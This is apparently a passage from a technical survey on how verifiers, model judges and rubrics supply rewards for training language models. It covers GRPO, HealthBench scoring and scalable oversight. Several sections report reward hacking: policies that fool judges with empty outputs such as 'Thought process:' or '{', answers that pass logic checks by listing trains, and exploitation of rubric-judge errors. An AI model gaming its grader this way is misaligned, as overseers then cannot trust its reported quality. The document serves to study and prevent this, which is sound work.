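A rule can also reward a correct answer that was only a guess. The training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options, where a random guess earns the full reward an eighth to a quarter of the time. Over many attempts, correct reasoning still earns more reward than guessing.

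### Scoring an answer against its group

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A reward is hard to interpret alone because the problem may have been easy. The older method, PPO, compares each reward with a prediction from a second model, which is usually about as large as the policy (the model being trained). Rewards are hard to predict during long reasoning because the policy may later revise what it has written.

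GRPO does without the second model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (16 for R1). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward $\bar{r}$ from each answer's reward $r_i$ and divides the result by $s$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, and limits the size of each update. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight answers when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. They are calculated with the sample standard deviation.

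| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

An answer has the strongest effect on training when it is the only one the verifier accepts, whether or not it is correct.

### Correct answers that rules reject

Rules for comparing answers are strict about form. In Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, the following correct answers failed a rule-based check:

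| Question | Reference answer | Answer that the rule rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Work done in pushing a box | 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m |
| Partial pressures of two vapours | 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | A sentence giving 30.0 torr for one and 26.32 torr for the other |
| Equation of a line in space | x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t |

A joule is the same as a newton-metre, so a physics teacher would accept the first answer. A programmer could add a rule for each of these cases, but there would always be others.

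Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested how accurately three widely used rule-based verifiers judge answers to mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o to label the answers as right or wrong, after checking that its labels closely matched human ones (a kappa of 0.93). Over 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set of problems. The verifiers also rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger reasoning models, so the problem grows as the model being trained improves.

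Whether a verifier accepts an answer also depends on how the developer sets it up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. One of those studies rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and found that the share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across four setups of common verifiers. The same study found a rule that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

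Rules work much worse outside mathematics and code. Huang and colleagues found that one rule-based verifier accepted only 47% of correct answers on a set of general science questions. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists law, healthcare, business and economics among the fields that rule-based training does not extend to.

### Language models as verifiers

Model judges therefore came back into reasoning training with a narrower task. A model-based verifier checks whether an answer means the same as the reference, rather than which answer is better.

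Ma and colleagues built a small verifier so that they could train reasoning models on many subjects. They collected about 230,000 questions with short answers from websites, covering fields such as physics, chemistry, finance and the humanities. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash tried each question eight times, and they dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained the verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on Gemini's checks of these answers. It reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's short answer, reasons about whether the two answers match, and writes true or false.

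In training, an accepted answer received 1 point, minus up to 0.5 if its length differed from the reference answer's. A response with no recognisable final answer received −0.5. Training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects, from 51.6% to 62.8%. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the verifier, because the training questions were also new.

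Huang and colleagues tested the verifier's contribution more directly by training the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same mathematics problems with different verifiers. They used a hybrid in which a rule checks every answer and a model rechecks only those that the rule rejects. The precision and recall in the table cover only answers that the rule had rejected. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted.

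| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Policy's average score at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rule, then a general 1.5B reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rule, then the same model after training as a verifier | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The model checks only the answers that the rule rejects, so despite its precision of 0.68, over 98% of the answers accepted by either the rule or the model were correct. The hybrid with the general model beat the rule by 2.3 points and added about 26% to the training time.

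The specially trained verifier was more accurate, but training with it produced a worse policy. Its rewards eventually diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers because the policy had learned to produce text that the verifier accepted even when it contained no correct answer.

Training can also use a reference answer without a verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* rewards the policy according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. On several tests, the resulting policies matched or beat those trained with a verifier. But Gupta and Joshi point out that this method, like exact matching, gives too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference.

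### Empty answers that verifiers accept

Some of the texts that fool model-based verifiers contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o marked responses consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, as correct up to 35% of the time. Phrases that only announce an answer, such as "Thought process:", also fooled verifiers. According to Gupta and Joshi, these responses fooled Llama 3 70B 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

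In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought process:". Anyone reading the outputs would notice this immediately, but someone looking only at the reward would think training was going very well.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* presents verifiers that accepted almost none of these responses because their training data included truncated responses labelled as incorrect. The verifiers were tested on a fixed set of known tricks, and nobody had yet trained a policy against the improved verifiers to see whether it would find new ones.

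Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that reason in writing before giving a verdict were easy to fool. xVerify, which outputs the verdict directly, was much harder to fool and was not hacked during a training run. Written reasoning makes reward models more accurate on many tests, but here it seems to have given the model being trained more to exploit.

Newer models vary widely in how often they accept non-answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen models from 2026 with reasoning mode off. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as the answer to 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B never accepted the brace, and accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems.

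### Answers that pass a rule without doing the task

An empty phrase won't get past a rule-based checker, but the checker may test too little. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied logic puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of several eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a general rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

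The verifier applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the right directions. It doesn't compare the rule's text with a reference, because the same rule can be written in many ways. However, an answer that just lists every eastbound train ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east") also passes this check, without explaining why those trains go east.

Helff and colleagues detect such answers by renaming the trains and cars and running the check again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. In their tests, the GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with verifiable rewards, sometimes gave lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Lists were more common on harder puzzles, with 40 in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.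 Some of GPT-5's answers looked like general rules but referred to particular cars by name.

These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the comparison alone doesn't show that verifiable rewards were responsible. Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of one model on the puzzles, one with the original check and the other with the check that renames objects. Only the copy trained with the original check increasingly gave answers that passed that check but failed when objects were renamed. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a small change to the checking rule can remove the incentive to give such answers.

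Weak tests don't always do this much harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks. One version earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and another by passing a different set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but after 400 steps the two versions' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points.

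Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. About half were wrong, and the others failed because of problems with the tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and the policy apparently did not learn to exploit the tests.

### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

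Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, at random. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. GRPO compares answers with each other, so what counts is the difference:

$$J = 1 - (\text{share of wrong answers accepted}) - (\text{share of right answers rejected})$$

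Here $J$ is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier, so the policy learns more slowly but still in the right direction. At $J = 0$, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, so the policy learns nothing.

In one study in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. Qwen models are also unusual. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21 points on the same test from random rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and some suspect it had seen the test problems before.

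Accuracy can collapse, however, when the policy can trigger the checker's errors at will. In another study in the review, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

### Predicting the first flaw that a policy exploits

A policy can only learn to exploit a flaw that it sometimes stumbles on. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the rate $p$ at which the policy produces a pattern with the rate $f$ at which the judge accepts it. With $N$ responses in each training step, the pattern's exposure is

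$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of times it is rewarded per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step, eight for each of 32 problems. One of their judges was the specially trained verifier from Huang and colleagues, which accepted "{" on 63% of problems. If a policy writes "{" in 3% of its responses, the exposure is 256 × 0.03 × 0.63, or about 4.8 rewarded responses per step. The general model used to make that verifier accepted "{" on only 13% of problems, which would reduce the exposure to about 1.

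To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The model rarely produces the 14 patterns in the study by itself, with only 19 matches in 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore introduced the patterns by first fine-tuning the model on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the patterns in varying amounts. Then they trained it for 300 steps with one of seven judges as the only source of reward.

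The policy came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, each time starting with the pattern that had the highest exposure. Predicting the first pattern from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been correct in 6 runs, and from the policy's rate alone in 2.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. The first exploited pattern in each run took off after earning a few hundred rewards, so patterns that earned rewards faster took off sooner. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to these runs predicts that a pattern with an exposure of 4.8 will be exploited at around step 55, with a 90% range of roughly 30 to 105. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs.

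The researchers then seeded two patterns at a time, in 3 to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit, and exploitation rose sharply within the predicted range. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule. The policy exploited a different pattern each time, so fixing only the flaw it exploits first is not enough. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs.

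These results help explain why Huang and colleagues' more accurate verifier did worse in training. It made fewer mistakes on ordinary answers, but it accepted "{" and "Thought process:" much more often than the general model.

### Why hard prompts matter

In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No pattern became common on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even when exposure reached 9.4.

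The difference arises because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. On hard problems, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses early in training, so an accepted "{" was often one of very few successes in its group. Its advantage was between 1.7 and 2.0. On easy problems, the same judges accepted almost two-thirds of responses, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

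Rejected attempts also count. A pattern that the judge accepts 63% of the time does far better than the average response on a hard problem, where the average is about 20%, but it gains nothing over an honest attempt on an easy problem, where the average is about 64%. This is awkward for developers, who need hard problems because a policy has little left to learn from easy ones.

The study covers one small policy and 14 known patterns, and the seeding made those patterns far more common than they naturally were. Three runs without seeding showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A larger policy might exploit unlisted flaws, which an audit of known patterns would miss. But the basic mechanism doesn't depend on seeding, since the policies in the earlier studies learned their exploits without it.

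Developers also can't find such errors from the training record alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if the record contains only the responses and the verifier's verdicts, it looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. This follows almost directly from the setup, but it means that collecting more of the same verdicts wouldn't help. Someone has to check a sample of accepted answers by other means. In the paper's experiments, using such checks to correct the training reduced wrongly accepted answers and increased correct ones.

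### Grading proofs

Checking the final answer doesn't work for a proof, because the problem already states what to prove. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data for this reason. Developers have since used models to grade proofs written in ordinary language, and have used programs to check formal proofs.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) takes the first approach. Its grader reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one that fails. A grader could give the right score but invent faults, so another model checks whether the faults are real, and the grader's reward depends on that check. The grader's scores then serve as rewards for the model that writes the proofs. That model also assesses its own proofs and gets a higher reward when its assessment is accurate. The trained model, given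 a lot of computing time, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students.

Formal checking removes the need to trust a grader's reading of a proof. A proof written in the language Lean is detailed enough for a program to check every step. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Suppose a translator turns a conjecture about even numbers into a theorem about even primes greater than 2. There are no such numbers, so the theorem is true and easy to prove, but it has no bearing on the conjecture. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that found empty statements like this one and others that can't be proved. They also report on a system that translates answers into Lean before proving them. About 15%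 of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Formal checking has nevertheless become common in AI mathematics. About 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). A person or a model has to check the other papers by following the argument.

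## Grading against written criteria in reinforcement learning

A reply to a worried patient has no final answer to match and no formal statement for a program to check. A judge can give the reply a single score, but that score has to cover accuracy, safety, completeness and tone. A rubric, like those teachers use to grade essays, lists separate criteria for the particular request, so the judge only has to decide whether the reply meets each one. Chen, Han and colleagues describe in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) how language model researchers first used rubrics for evaluation and later as a source of reward.

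Training with a rubric usually works like this:

1. An expert or a language model writes criteria for each prompt, such as "advises calling an ambulance".
2. The writer gives each criterion a weight. Criteria that describe faults can have negative weights.
3. The policy writes several answers to the prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet for each answer.
4. A program combines the marks into one reward per answer.
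5. A training method such as GRPO makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable.

### HealthBench

The best-known rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote criteria for the reply to each one. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring rule. If $p_k$ is the value of a criterion and $s_k$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it does not,

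$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k p_k s_k}{\sum_{p_k>0} p_k}$$

A final score below 0 counts as 0.

Suppose a rubric has criteria worth +10, +5 and −8, and the third describes a dangerous mistake. A reply that meets the first and third earns 10 − 8 = 2 of 15 possible points, or 0.13. A reply that meets only the second earns 5 of 15, or 0.33, so it scores higher than the fuller reply that contains the mistake.

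In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure is falling after a joint bleed. The rubric gives 10 points for an immediate instruction to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it subtracts 10 if the reply never says to call for help. A reply that only mentioned fluids earned 7 − 10 = −3 of 25 points, which counts as 0. Leaving out the call for help lowered its raw score by 20 points, because two criteria cover the same omission.

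A training reward can also give points for avoiding a fault. Under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the reply that earned 2 of 15 points would earn 10 of 23, and an empty reply would earn 8 of 23. This only shifts and rescales the scores, so GRPO would treat the replies the same way as before. Raising negative scores to 0 would change training, because a bad reply and a terrible one that both scored below 0 would now get the same reward.

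### The grader compared with physicians

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to mark the HealthBench criteria and checked its marks on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether a reply directs someone with an emergency to urgent care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the check uses 60,896 marks from 186 physicians. OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet". Physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a grader that always wrote "met" would match 77% of their marks but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

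GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' marks. Physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases, so matching their level of agreement is not a very high standard. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.672 between physicians and 0.698 for Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model. On these criteria, then, a model's marks match a physician's about as well as another physician's do.

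Most HealthBench criteria, however, apply to just one conversation, and OpenAI's check covers none of these. In the 3,474 rubrics that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's AI summaries, 85% of the criteria were of this kind. Changing the grader can also affect these criteria differently from those shared across conversations. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on single-conversation criteria and stricter on shared ones, so no single correction makes the two graders' scores comparable.

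People still disagree when a verdict is split into separate criteria. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, two physicians gave the same mark on 75.6% of 911 items, for a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect.

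### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using a reference answer. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. An essential criterion requires the response to recommend about 150 units over four hours, and a less important one requires it to explain why a full correction would be risky.

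The main baseline was a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method beat it by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000. In the rubric rows of the table, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score.

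| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the rubric's advantage over plain scoring therefore came from the reference answer.

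The HealthBench gains warrant some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, since those questions have known answers.

Weighting criteria by importance and penalizing common mistakes made little difference. The policy scored 37.2% with full rubrics, 37.2% without the penalties for common mistakes, and 38.8% without the importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the penalties they write are too vague to help.

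### Separate marks or one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using the same rubric. In the first, the judge marked each criterion and a program added up the weighted marks. In the second, the judge read all the criteria and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. Training on the overall score produced the best policies. Fixed weights are hard to set well, and a judge reading the whole answer can adjust for how criteria interact.

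Separate marks for each criterion are easier to audit than an overall score, because a developer can see which criterion earned the points. A judge giving an overall score can also let an answer's strengths outweigh a serious failure. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming request whose rubric required a complete replacement for a function. The judge noted that one answer lacked the replacement but still chose it for its better explanation.

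Adding up marks can have the same effect. Another rubric in *RubricBench* required a real professional quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge noted that both answers failed the quarterback requirement, then picked the one that met more of the remaining criteria. FrontierCode's blocking criteria avoid this problem.

### Checklists written from weak answers

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues wrote their criteria as yes-or-no questions. Small models answered an instruction, then the larger Qwen2.5-72B wrote a checklist of the ways such answers could fail and gave each item a weight out of 100. The researchers made checklists for 130,000 instructions this way.

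The 72B model also judged the answers. It scored each answer 25 times on each item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where code could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, a program's result counted for half of the item's score. The researchers compared pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item, and trained the 7B model on these preferences with DPO.

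The first three tests in the table measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The other two are the chatbot comparisons described earlier, with length control for AlpacaEval.

| Source of preferences | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
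| 72B judge, one overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence for checklists, because the same judge produced both sets of preferences. In one example, the judge assessed Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?" Without a checklist, it gave 100 to both a good translation and a string of garbled text, but with the checklist it gave them 95.2 and 0.

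The paper's title overstates its results. The Skywork reward model did better than checklists on both chatbot comparisons, and checklists gained only 0.1 points on the strict version of IFEval. But checklists were more consistent, since training with Skywork made the model worse on two of the five tests.

Checklists derived from weak answers worked better than those based on the instruction alone, with a FollowBench score of 75.3 compared with 72.8. But in early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, which could still satisfy the checklist. The researchers then added the same item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone.

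### Kimi K2's self-critique

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, acts as its own critic on tasks that have no checkable answer, according to the announcement on Kimi's website. It compares pairs of its own answers using a rubric. The rubric includes core values, such as clarity and objectivity, and fixed rules, such as not opening with praise, according to DigitalOcean's summary of the method. K2 also trains on tasks with verifiable answers, and Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the critic.

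A critic that compares only its own answers can't favour them over another model's, but it can still reward their recurring flaws. The rule against opening with praise guards against one such flaw. Moonshot's published benchmark scores are for the finished model, so they don't show how much the rubric reward contributed.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts are expensive, and training can require rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts. *RubricBench* tests whether models can write criteria as good as people's. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. People wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Judges then chose the better answer under three conditions.

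| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven judges in this comparison scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with their own. Having a model write more rubrics for the same request did not help. Guessing would score 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with its own rubric and 75.4% with just two of the human criteria.

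When models wrote rubrics, they tended to miss requirements that the request didn't state. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric required the answer to point out that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. Across five methods for generating rubrics, the models' criteria covered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria.

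These results seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, whose model-written rubrics trained a policy as well as physicians' rubrics did. The results probably differ because the models that wrote Gunjal's rubrics worked from reference answers, while the models in *RubricBench* saw only the request. Without a reference answer, model-written rubrics did worse in both studies. The gap in *RubricBench* is probably also larger than it would be on ordinary requests, because its pairs were chosen to mislead judges.

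When no reference exists, a model can derive criteria by contrasting better and worse answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes methods that do this, and others that revise the criteria as the policy changes. Revision lets a rubric cover faults that appear only during training.

Letting the policy write its own criteria is riskier. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a policy to write a rubric and then an answer that meets it, and warns that the policy could earn an easy reward by writing a few trivial criteria. The method therefore also grades the answer against a rubric that the policy did not write.

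### Errors in marking criteria

A judge can misapply even a good rubric. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on long outputs from AI agents. They collected 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for coding agents' work records, which averaged about 49,000 tokens each. Two groups of people independently marked every criterion, agreed on 90.4%, and rechecked the rest.

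The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones. Guessing scores 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |

The best model judges score almost as well as the human graders, whose scores are slightly inflated because the final labels were based on their own marks. Cheaper models, which developers are more likely to use for millions of training verdicts, do much worse on coding records. In one case, an agent was instructed not to reveal passwords or mention that rule. It refused to paste a key but explained that the workspace had a rule against exposing secrets. The judge approved the refusal and missed that the agent had revealed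 the rule.

If a judge is right on 90% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will make at least one error on 72% of rubrics with 12 criteria. Errors may be more common in ordinary use than in the test by Peng and colleagues, who removed ambiguous criteria and those that combined several conditions.

Written criteria don't necessarily prevent self-preference. The judges that Ansari and colleagues tested had five criteria and still showed it. Those judges ranked whole answers, so marking criteria one at a time might reduce the effect. As a precaution, *JHealthBench-L* reports a second grader's ranking for any model from the same developer as the main grader.

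### Policies that exploit the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far a policy exploits a judge's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in reward must come from the judges, not the criteria.

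Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new marks that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new marks}}$$

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. The training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Newly met criteria include many borderline cases, where judges often disagree, so a rise in the rate during training is better evidence of exploitation than the rate itself.

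GPT-5.4 sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from all the runs into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

| What the judge does | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Names the drug and its dose | Only the drug's name |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Warns against driving | A note that the drug causes drowsiness |
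| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | Recommends an iron test | Advice to have a check-up |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both. Most errors of the first kind involved criteria that joined two requirements with "and". Splitting such criteria in two is an easy precaution.

Running three expensive judges throughout training is impractical for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric $C$ in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable the policy finds those answers without the rubric:

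$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

The logarithms are averages per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards 0 as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in its prompt. Within each run, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

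Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to study how a policy exploits them. This lets them identify when the exploitation starts and test whether an AI agent can find that moment in the training logs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent exploitation by removing a random subset of the criteria at each training step.

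### Faults that the rubric leaves out

A policy can also gain reward without giving better answers if the rubric omits something important, even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel judges compare the original model's answers with those of the policy trained on medical prompts with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

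The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained policy's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors or content it should avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. The share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for things to avoid.

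The comparison without a rubric also relies on models, and no people judged the answers. A bias towards length can't explain the result, because such a bias would have favoured the trained policy. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test whether adding more criteria for faults would solve the problem.

The same policy's HealthBench score rose until the end of training. HealthBench also gives most of its weight, about 76%, to things an answer should contain, so its score can fail to reflect the same decline in quality. This is another reason to be cautious about the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Developers who train with rubrics therefore also need an evaluation that doesn't use them.

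Better judges and random removal of criteria can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts. The item that Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist is a simpler repair. It covers relevance and conciseness, two of the qualities that fell in the medical experiment, but not factual errors, which a judge can mark only if it can detect them.

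## Using model judges in research on overseeing AI

Even a complete rubric is useless if nobody can tell whether an answer meets it. People already have trouble checking long programs, or summaries of texts they have no time to read. Researchers call the study of this problem scalable oversight. In the earliest work, models pointed out faults to human raters. Later, models replaced the raters in experiments, and since 2024 they have increasingly supervised training and testing.

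### Critiques for human raters

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a language model to find faults in summaries by imitating criticisms written by people, and left a person to judge the summaries. The same model also wrote summaries, each covering one aspect of a text. In one example, a hard-working king is revealed at the end of a story to be "Minecraft Steve". The summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique identified the setting as a video game.

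Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help by asking labellers to list the faults in a summary. Some labellers worked alone, and others could pick from eight critiques by the model. The texts were long, and the researchers told labellers to read only as much as they needed. Labellers working alone found fault with 54% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 78% and 4.9 for those who had critiques.

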